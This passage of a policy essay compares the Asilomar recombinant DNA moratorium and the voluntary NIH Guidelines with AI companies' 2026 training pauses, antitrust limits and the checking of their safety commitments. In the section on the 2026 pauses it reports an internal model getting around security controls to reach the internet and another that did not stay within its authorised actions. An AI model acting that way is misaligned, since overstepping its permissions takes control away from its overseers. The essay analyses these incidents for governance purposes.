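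The organisers kept the agenda narrow as well. Baltimore announced at the opening that the conference would not discuss the genetic engineering of people or the use of the technique in weapons. Few of those attending had much experience with dangerous germs. Ephraim Anderson, who ran Britain's reference laboratory for gut infections, called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". Krimsky complained that nobody represented environmental interests and that the conference ignored commercial uses.

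Berg defended the meeting in his 2004 essay by arguing that the neglected issues were still far off, while scientists were waiting to do the risky experiments. That is a fair defence for gene therapy or modified crops, since a three-day meeting could not have settled everything, but it is weaker for weapons. The working group on plasmids thought that military use might be the greatest danger of all and wanted a treaty to ban it. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and their spokesman endorsed the consensus, but a promise among academics could not bind a secret military programme. According to a Federation of American Scientists account quoted by Grace, it emerged after the fall of the Soviet Union that recombinant DNA techniques had been used in biological weapons.

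### Berg's reasons for doubting that it would work again

By 2004 people were calling for new Asilomar conferences on stem cells, gene therapy and genetically modified food. Berg wrote in his essay that he expected them to fail, partly because conditions had been more favorable in the 1970s. The danger had appeared suddenly then, which made agreement seem urgent, and the scientists had earned public trust and acted before a lasting opposition formed.

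The participants at Asilomar disagreed about the risks, but they also had a reason to compromise, because they wanted the research to go forward and did not want other people to write the rules. Someone who believes research on embryos is wrong has no such reason, because a compromise would still allow some of it. Berg thought only politics, where the majority wins, could settle such disputes.

He listed economic self-interest first among the things that complicate newer controversies, but he mentioned it in a single clause and didn't explain how it would make the model fail. His 2008 warning about corporate scientists goes further. One explanation, suggested by his account of public trust, is that people would be slower to believe a company than they were to believe the biologists, because the company's pause might also protect its lead. Commercial interests also make waiting more expensive.

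Like the Asilomar scientists, AI developers want their work to continue and would rather help write the rules than have outsiders do it. Berg thought this was important, and by that part of his argument, AI developers should find it easier to agree than people arguing about stem cells do. But they have far more money at stake than the biologists did.

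## Pausing when competing companies do the research

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or delayed part of their work several times between the summer and the end of November 2026, and each acted alone. In September the heads of four leading developers said within a single day that the industry should slow down, but by early December they had not agreed on a joint pause.

### Choices in designing a pause

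Like the biologists in 1974, AI developers who want a pause have to decide who stops, what they stop, how long they stop and who checks. Deciding what to stop is harder for AI developers because they build a model in stages.

During pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, the developer trains the model on a very large amount of text. The developer then usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts it according to how well it did. Staff test the resulting model and may use it in their own research, and the company eventually sells access to it.

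Holding back a release protects the public from customers who would misuse the model, but it does not help if the model misbehaves during training or testing, as happened in several of the 2026 incidents. It also leaves the company free to use the model to build a better one. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

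A fixed-length pause is easy to follow, but it may end before anyone has solved the problem. A conditional pause lasts until the safeguards are ready, though the company itself usually decides when they are. The 1974 letter combined the two, with conditions for resuming and a planned review.

A pause in training is harder to verify than a pause in sales because training takes place on private computers. Outsiders mostly have to take a company's word that it has stopped, and why. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relays a Bloomberg report that Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary joint pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September. Around the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because its new model, Astra, was using so much computing power. A company that is short of computing power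 may have reasons besides safety to train less.

### The 2023 letter and the pledge that Anthropic dropped

In March 2023, a letter from the Future of Life Institute proposed that AI developers jointly halt training for six months. It also asked that outsiders be able to verify the pause and that governments impose one if the developers did not act quickly. The developers kept training, and governments did not impose a pause. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

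Like Berg's letter, the 2023 letter was fairly narrow, covering only models more powerful than GPT-4. But Berg's signatories included the people who would otherwise have done the experiments, while most of the 2023 signatories had no control over the laboratories they were addressing.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers could not have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models provide rich evidence of what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for Amodei, whose company would have had to stop. The biologists also had no dangerous organism to study in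 1974, but they used their pause to work out how to contain one.

Anthropic's pledge, by contrast, covered only one company and was conditional. Its first safety framework, in 2023, committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. In February 2026 it rewrote the framework and dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

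There is a case for the change, because a company that stops while close rivals continue loses influence over the field and may not make anyone much safer. But Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that will pause only if it has a significant lead may never have to. The newsletter Transformer titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*, which proved premature. Pauses did follow, but they were at Anthropic's discretion, because the change had ended a promise that outsiders could have held the company to.

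Employees also pressed for restraint, in a public letter in July 2026. One signatory, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, estimated a roughly 40 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse. The signatory was uneasy with the letter's talk of realising AI's potential and thought avoiding catastrophe was a more pressing reason to slow down. The letter did not stop any training. Two months later, Amodei, who could commit a company to pacing the frontier, took up the idea in his essay.

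### The pauses of 2026

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes OpenAI's August pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety. For two weeks, OpenAI suspended the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Astra still began reaching customers in early September.

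The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet, Business Standard reports. The Associated Press reported at the time that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

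Anthropic's earlier pauses were narrower. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted hacking tests run with outside parties and suspended some riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. Amodei says the company also kept its Mythos model from release for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models altogether (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

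The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November moved pretraining from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no incident had prompted it and that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the internal numbers that a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic will extend the delay if the results do not satisfy it by January.

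Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable, but may use it for safety work. Anthropic aims to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help.

| Pause | What stopped | Length | Trigger | Cost | Who could confirm it |
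|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking ability | Weeks of training | OpenAI staff |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests; riskier training tasks | Several weeks | Incidents during tests | Weeks of tests and some training | Anthropic staff |
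| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it trusts new safeguards | Unauthorised internet access | A "real competitive cost", by its own account | OpenAI staff |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | No date | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | The October launch | Anyone, as to release |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | No incident | Six weeks or more, partly offset by smaller research | Staff and, in principle, embedded evaluators |
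| Anthropic, waiting period | Using a new model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Worry about self-improvement | Two weeks' use in that research | Staff and, in principle, embedded evaluators |

Three of these pauses lasted weeks or had a minimum length set in weeks, whereas the biologists' moratorium lasted seven months. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and there is some support for his view. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

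Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though the company also published a notable result in cryptography that day, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise. OpenAI accepted a different financial cost. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

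### A game with two companies

A simple game shows why companies that would all prefer a pause may still continue their research. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Each cell gives the value of an outcome to one company, and its rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company continues** | 5 | 1 |

If the rival pauses, the company gets 5 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If the rival continues, the company gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. So the company continues either way. The rival reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when each could have had 3 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

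Now suppose a company expects a penalty, *p*, if it continues. If its rival pauses, pausing is better when 3 > 5 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 2. If its rival continues, pausing is better when 0 > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1. So when the expected penalty exceeds 2, pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does.

If the prize for continuing alone is 50 instead of 5, the first condition becomes 3 > 50 − *p*, so the penalty must exceed 47. With a penalty between 1 and 47, each company would pause if its rival continued and continue if its rival paused, so one would probably pause while the other takes the lead.

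An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it, so if outsiders would catch only one violation in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 20 in the first version of the game and 470 in the second. It therefore matters a great deal that, for most of the training pauses in 2026, only the company's own staff could confirm that training had stopped.

In the game's terms, the biologists of 1974 faced a modest penalty for breaking the pause (embarrassment and perhaps a lost grant) and a small prize, because they couldn't claim credit in a journal without admitting the breach. If the prize for continuing alone had dropped below 3, nobody would have needed a penalty to keep waiting while others waited. An AI company doesn't risk losing an NIH grant, can profit without publishing, and may win a large share of a very large market.

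The danger itself acts as a penalty, but one that also falls on companies that paused. Suppose each company loses 4 if either continues, whether through a disaster or through a harsh law that follows one. If its rival pauses, a company now gets 5 − 4 = 1 by continuing and 3 by pausing, so pausing is better. If its rival continues, it gets −4 by pausing and −3 by continuing, so continuing is better. Each company's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. AI executives describe something close to this when they say they would slow down if everyone did.

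Companies also face this choice repeatedly, which can help them sustain a pause. Suppose each will pause as long as the other does, and will continue for good after one breach. Let *d* be the value of the next round relative to the present one. Pausing forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). A breach brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Pausing is at least as good when *d* is ½ or more. If a breach brings 50 instead of 5, *d* must be at least 47/49, or about 0.96, so the companies would have to value the next round almost as much as the present one. The threat to continue for good also fails if the companies cannot observe each other, or if one of them expects the winner of this round to stay ahead permanently.

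In the first table, a company that pauses alone gets 0, which doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic did so. OpenAI most likely paused because its own incidents had raised its expected loss from continuing, through lawsuits, lost customers or worse. No incident prompted Anthropic's November delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit, and that other companies copy them after losing candidates. If so, the goodwill from a short pause may make up for what the company loses by pausing, though it is much less likely to do so for a long pause.

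### Antitrust and the option of stopping alone

American antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially suspicious of agreements to restrict output, because these usually raise prices. A joint promise not to train or sell better models could look like such an agreement, and good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against a professional body's ban on competitive bidding, even though the body argued that such bidding would lead engineers to produce unsafe work. The biologists had little to fear from antitrust law in 1974, because they were not selling anything.

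Companies could more easily defend a common safety test than a common limit on how fast they develop AI, since shared standards often help customers. In his September essay, Amodei proposed both but conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, responded by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show their proposal to be a bid for regulatory capture. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) summarises his point as that the companies don't need Washington's permission. Altman partly agreed, welcoming a federal framework but saying that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*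 (2026).

Sacks is right about the law, because a company that decides by itself to train less has made no agreement with anyone. It may even copy a rival's pause, as long as the two did not arrange it together. Altman's promise to admit embedded evaluators came within hours of Amodei's, which shows that companies can copy each other quickly when the burden is fairly small.

But being free to pause unilaterally does not solve the problem in the game, where a company does badly if it stops while its rival continues. Both companies prefer a joint pause, but each must be confident that the other will stop too, and antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree on this. Sacks's test is therefore a poor guide to the companies' sincerity, because a company could honestly want a joint pause and still decline to stop alone. Both have since done some of what he asked. OpenAI's broad pause came within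 two weeks of his challenge, and Anthropic's training delay came in November.

An exemption from antitrust law would need political support, and there was little in September. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

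Amodei argues that if a slowdown sets democratic countries back by more than their lead over China, Chinese developers will overtake them. He says that lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, so by his reasoning a pause that excludes China could last a year at most.

### What Amodei and OpenAI propose

In both essays, Amodei asks for slower progress, not a complete halt. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build the technology first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

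In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. The blogger also wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. That is a good question, because the worry about China applies only to a pause that leaves China out.

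In September Amodei proposed a three-step plan that relied heavily on companies working together. It started with embedded evaluators, followed by common standards and limits among developers in democratic countries, and then agreements with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him explaining that he wanted a voluntary effort alongside regulation because laws take time and AI is moving quickly. He expected international agreement to be easiest on banning obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and hardest on a speed limit for self-improving AI.

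By November Amodei had made legislation central to his proposals. Two of his five principles for a federal law directly concern the pace of development. One would limit recursive self-improvement, partly by making companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve its successors. A government agency could extend the wait. The other would slow frontier AI development as a whole. Amodei considers capping the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, but prefers to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

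Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with evidence that people can still monitor what the models are doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that it thinks every frontier developer should be willing to say the same.

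OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 is roughly equivalent to choosing the next word from ten equally likely options, so lower is better. The company calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its results over time.

Perplexity would be an awkward basis for a joint limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because the figures come from its internal code. Amodei nonetheless welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale.

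The two companies agree that progress past a threshold should depend on better safeguards and that rules should cover their competitors. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In the game, the same uncertainty keeps companies from pausing together.

OpenAI's and Amodei's plans differ on enforcement. OpenAI's plan relies on agreement among developers and does not specify where the first limit would be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Without those details, it adds little to the penalty a company would expect for continuing. Amodei's plan, which needs Congress to act, would give agencies or licensed auditors the power to test models and block them, so it comes closer to changing what a company gains by going ahead alone.

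Anthropic's waiting period gives some idea of how much difference a binding rule might make. Amodei is willing to impose 14 days on his company when its rivals don't have to wait, but he would accept 60 to 90 days if the law applied to all of them.

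## Extending research rules to private firms

Biotechnology companies also had to decide how far to restrain themselves when no law required it. The 1976 NIH Guidelines did not bind firms that took no NIH money. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have extended the rules to industry, but none reached the floor of either house. NIH invited firms to follow the Guidelines voluntarily. Most apparently did, though hardly anyone checked whether they were complying.

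### The gap in the 1976 Guidelines

Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy noticed the gap almost at once. In July 1976 they urged President Ford to ensure that researchers in every sector followed the rules, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Ford set up a committee of federal agencies, which searched for an existing statute that would cover all such research. In March 1977 it concluded that no law or combination of laws clearly did, according to *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), the Office of Technology Assessment's report for Congress.

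The NIH Guidelines were compulsory for some company research. By 1981, an institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to apply them to all its other recombinant DNA projects, whoever paid for them. That rule would cover a company's experiments in a university laboratory, like the ones Genentech first paid for, but not the same experiments in the company's own building. New York State, Maryland and several towns, including Princeton and Berkeley, also made the Guidelines compulsory by law, so some firms had to follow rules that were voluntary elsewhere.

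Control through funding has the same weakness in other fields. In 1980 the US government disbanded the only board that could approve federally funded research on in vitro fertilisation, which in effect ended the funding. Private clinics continued the research. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan argues that the government lost the ability to control or even monitor the work by not funding it.

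### The race to clone insulin

In the late 1970s, teams at Harvard, Genentech and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) competed to make bacteria produce insulin. Diabetics then relied on insulin from pigs and cattle, so the market was obvious. The teams worked under different restrictions because their funding and sources of DNA differed.

Early in 1977, Axel Ullrich at UCSF cloned the rat insulin gene, using the plasmid pBR322 to carry it into bacteria. The RAC had provisionally approved pBR322 in mid-January, but the Guidelines prohibited its use until the NIH director certified it, which he had not yet done. Peter Seeburg, also at UCSF, had cloned the rat growth hormone gene in the same plasmid. Cook-Deegan writes that Ullrich and his colleagues learned of their mistake on 1 March. The head of the laboratory, William Rutter, discussed it with NIH's deputy director and recommended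 destroying the bacteria, which Ullrich did on 19 March. Ullrich then cloned the gene again in a different plasmid, which NIH certified on 18 April. On 23 May, Rutter and his colleague Howard Goodman announced their success to the press without mentioning the breach.

The story was public by October, when The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the researchers claimed to have destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error, although by Cook-Deegan's dates they took 18 days. The newspaper also reported that scientists were asking how the San Francisco group had finished so quickly under the strict rules when similar experiments were taking a Harvard group much longer.

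The breach created no hazard. Cook-Deegan describes the certified replacement as less safe than pBR322, so the rules briefly pushed Ullrich towards the worse option. But even though he worked at a university that could lose federal grants, the public did not hear of the breach for about seven months.

Genentech's partners at the City of Hope, a medical centre near Los Angeles, assembled the DNA for human insulin from chemicals instead of extracting it from human cells. The 1976 Guidelines set precautions partly by the source of the DNA and reserved some of the tightest for DNA from humans and other primates. One fear was that scientists might unknowingly copy a hidden virus along with the gene they wanted. Building the gene themselves avoided that risk. Genentech could therefore use ordinary laboratories for work that would have required high containment with natural human DNA. The Harvard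 group, by contrast, had to take its attempt at human insulin to a secure British government laboratory at Porton Down.

Genentech announced its human insulin in September 1978. The company was free to ignore the Guidelines but had little reason to, because of the method it used. The most famous commercial project of the period is therefore a poor test of whether a firm would follow voluntary rules that slowed it down.

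The rules do not fully explain Genentech's victory, either. A paper in the National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) attributes the company's commercial success to the difference between its goals and those of university departments. Genentech wanted a product it could patent and license, and its success led to a royalty agreement with the drug company Eli Lilly.

### How the 1980 scheme worked

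In May 1979 the RAC voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support requiring institutions without NIH funding, including private firms, to follow the Guidelines. But Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, chose to continue with a voluntary scheme, which NIH added to the Guidelines in January 1980 as Part VI.

A firm that joined first set up an institutional biosafety committee, like those universities already had. The committee needed at least five members, and at least a fifth had to come from outside the firm and represent the surrounding community. It reviewed the firm's recombinant DNA projects and approved those that met the Guidelines. Members could not review a project in which they had a direct financial interest, a rule that is sensible for a university but harder to apply at a company whose scientists own shares.

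The firm could send NIH a list of the committee's members, and NIH would check that the committee met the requirements. The firm could also register its experiments, ask NIH what a rule meant, or have NIH certify a new combination of bacterium and plasmid. According to Talbot, 51 companies had registered committees by 1983.

Companies worried that competitors would read whatever they submitted. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request federal records, with exceptions for trade secrets. Under Part VI, a firm could show its papers to a government information officer before formally submitting them. If the officer thought NIH would have to release them, the firm got them back. NIH also had to consult the firm about the wording of any public notice that involved confidential information.

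This helped persuade firms to take part, but it also let them withhold safety information from NIH even when officials did not accept that it was a trade secret. Firms had some reason to be cautious. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, written while he was NIH director, Fredrickson acknowledged that NIH had limited power to protect confidential data.

NIH could not fine a firm that broke the rules, close its laboratory, or penalize it in any other way. Patricia King, a lawyer on the RAC, told a meeting in June 1980 that voluntary compliance was "the worst of all possible worlds". She complained that the committee was endorsing industrial projects without any authority over them.

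### Reviewing production above ten litres

Companies needed NIH's agreement most when they wanted to grow bacteria in bulk. The Guidelines prohibited cultures larger than ten litres unless researchers had thoroughly characterised the DNA and shown that it contained no harmful sequences. NIH, not the company, decided whether a project met that standard. No factory could make a drug ten litres at a time, so every successful product would exceed the limit.

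*Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) notes that work on recombinant insulin began before the government had guidelines for large-scale production. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee started reviewing companies' applications in September 1979. NIH followed the committee's advice in approving large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone, interferon and other products.

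Expert review could catch serious omissions. One applicant did not tell the RAC that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve toxin. A member who knew the species pointed this out, and the committee rejected the application. But the RAC discussed industrial applications in closed session to protect trade secrets, and some members who objected to the secrecy stayed away. It also had no specialist in industrial fermentation until January 1981, more than a year after it began assessing factories.

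NIH made some early approvals conditional on a right to inspect the plant, and the Office of Technology Assessment records that it carried out at least one inspection. The review then became lighter in stages:

| Date | Rule for cultures above ten litres |
|---|---|
| 1976 | The Guidelines set the ten-litre limit |
| September 1979 | Applicants must describe their laboratory practices and containment equipment |
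| April 1980 | NIH publishes containment levels for large-scale work and recommends a safety officer, plus health checks for workers at the P3 level |
| September 1980 | Applicants need only name the containment level, and the firm's own committee judges whether the plant meets it |
| October 1990 | The RAC backs a lighter set of precautions for harmless organisms |

The change in September 1980 mattered most for compliance. The RAC stopped asking for details of the equipment, though it still examined the biology of each application. Its members could visit a factory to gather information, but not to enforce anything. Firms still complained that they needed a new approval each time they scaled up the same project.

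By 1990 laboratory equipment had outgrown the ten-litre limit. The National Institutes of Health's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (1990) record a scientist from Eli Lilly remarking that universities could buy 14- or 15-litre equipment off the shelf. The committee voted 20 to 0 for the lighter precautions, subject to a final text. Rebecca Goldburg of the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, objected that the precautions were vague and would let companies avoid rules that the EPA was then writing. Supporters replied that the Guidelines already directed users to obey environmental regulations.

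NIH was relaxing the rules for universities too, so this history is not simply one of industry gradually getting its way. By early 1981, about 85 percent of permitted experiments needed only the lowest level of containment, and about 97 percent needed no federal registration or review. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, helped propose turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code for everyone. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that in February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

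### Why firms followed the rules

The Office of Technology Assessment thought that fear of lawsuits gave firms a reason to follow the Guidelines. If an escaped organism hurt someone, a court would probably treat the Guidelines as the standard of reasonable care, and a company that had ignored them would look negligent. Firms also wanted to avoid legislation, and a scandal at one company could have led to a law that bound them all.

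Public opinion also gave companies a reason to comply. Fogleman (1987) observes in *Regulating Science* that as NIH relaxed the Guidelines, people increasingly suspected scientists of hiding dangers because of lucrative deals with industry. A company that openly refused to follow even the looser rules would have confirmed this suspicion.

At one point there was also a small reward for compliance. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* explains that inventors could shorten the processing of a patent application by as much as six months. To qualify, those doing recombinant DNA research had to certify that they followed the Guidelines, except for any parts that would make them lose trade secrets or patent rights.

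Low cost was probably the most important reason. Drug companies already took similar precautions to keep their products free of contamination, and most firms had not yet built their plants when the debate began, so they had little to refit. Some drug companies did lose time building better containment facilities, and European groups gained about a year's head start on cloning the hepatitis B virus while the American rules prohibited it. But the rules became cheaper to follow almost every year.

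This limits what AI developers can learn from the scheme. Their safety frameworks call for stronger safeguards as models become more capable, so compliance should become more expensive over time. Biotechnology firms showed that companies will follow voluntary rules that are cheap and getting cheaper, but they had little chance to show whether companies will keep following them as costs rise.

The threat of legislation also fades. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment worried that companies entering the field late might be tempted to take shortcuts, because they would be behind their competitors and would not have experienced the years when a law had seemed inevitable.

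### What nobody could know without inspections

The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies had broken the rules. But almost nobody was looking for violations inside companies, so they could have gone undetected unless someone reported them.

By 1981 there were three known violations of the Guidelines, none of which threatened health or the environment. NIH accepted that the first two were misunderstandings and was still investigating the third. The UCSF case was presumably one of the first two. In a recent case at another laboratory, the investigator's own graduate students seem to have raised the alarm. Company employees who did the same would have had to worry about losing their jobs and disclosing trade secrets.

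Even at universities, some breaches probably went unrecorded. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 saw sloppy procedures, and wrote that among the younger researchers it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules. These researchers worked under the threat of losing grants, a threat companies did not face.

It is also hard to say what share of the industry the 51 registered companies made up. A 1980 Senate bill would have required firms to report their genetic engineering work to the government, but Congress did not act on it. Without mandatory reporting, NIH could not identify companies that stayed out of the scheme.

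The industry's good safety record also does not show whether firms complied with the Guidelines. Recombinant DNA turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared, so a firm's carelessness would usually have done no harm. The record is consistent with widespread compliance, but also with a fair number of harmless breaches. National Institutes of Health minutes from 1990 record a RAC member's view that the Guidelines had become a code of practice for the industry. This is plausible, and the Federal Register (1994) shows that NIH kept a section on voluntary compliance in that year's edition. But a code of practice describes what firms expect of one another, and some may not meet those expectations.

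### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies later wrote their own rules for selling made-to-order DNA. A customer sends a supplier a computer file containing a genetic sequence, and the supplier makes the DNA and ships it. *The Biorisk Question*, an essay from the biotechnology company Asimov, points out that someone who wanted the DNA of a dangerous organism once had to obtain a physical sample, usually from a well-guarded collection. With synthesis, they need only the sequence file.

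In 2009, five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agree to compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and to check who their customers are. They may refuse a suspicious order or report it to the police. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80 percent of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity. The US health department published its own voluntary guidance in 2010.

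The consortium's coverage is impressive for a voluntary scheme, but a customer whom one supplier refuses can try another. Screening DNA orders also costs money and delays them, so suppliers outside the consortium can undercut its members. Benchtop machines let laboratories make DNA without ordering it. Software can also help design proteins unlike any in nature, which screening against known threats might miss.

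Outsiders can test this scheme more easily than anyone could test the one from 1980, because they can place an order. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and sent them to 38 suppliers, 36 of which filled them. The result revealed a weakness that the consortium's coverage figure did not show. It does not mean that suppliers ignore screening altogether, because the fragments were not dangerous by themselves and the researchers were trying to evade the checks.

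Governments have moved slowly towards making screening compulsory. President Biden's order of October 2023 told agencies to make recipients of federal research money buy only from suppliers that screen. Asimov describes a White House order as requiring all suppliers to screen, but this one did not. Its method is close to the one NIH used in 1976 and has the same gap, since private buyers can spend their own money on orders from suppliers that don't screen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that May he told officials to revise or replace the screening rules that came from it.

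Newer proposals would apply to the suppliers themselves. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA in the European Union. In the United States, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in 2026 that would have the Commerce Department require screening. Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to support such laws, because their competitors would bear the same cost.

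## Checking whether AI developers keep their promises

The researchers who tested DNA suppliers only had to place orders. AI developers' promises are harder to test, because many are vague and most concern what a company does in private.

### Turning a promise into a test

In 2023, AI companies' commitments to the White House included "empowering trust and safety teams", the employees who deal with misuse of their products. The commitment doesn't define "empowering", so nobody can check it as written. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead checked whether each company identifies such a team and whether its documents show that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. They searched for the documents, gave one point for enough evidence and zero otherwise, and recorded the source for each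 score. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, got the point.

Anyone who checks a voluntary promise similarly has to choose an act that outsiders could observe, look for evidence of it, score the result and note what they could not see. A zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work but published nothing about it.

### The 2023 White House commitments

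Seven companies signed the eight commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, so a company that never built such a model had promised very little. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. That is only moderate agreement, since two people scoring at random would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments.

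| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models to look for dangers ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Use AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
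| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

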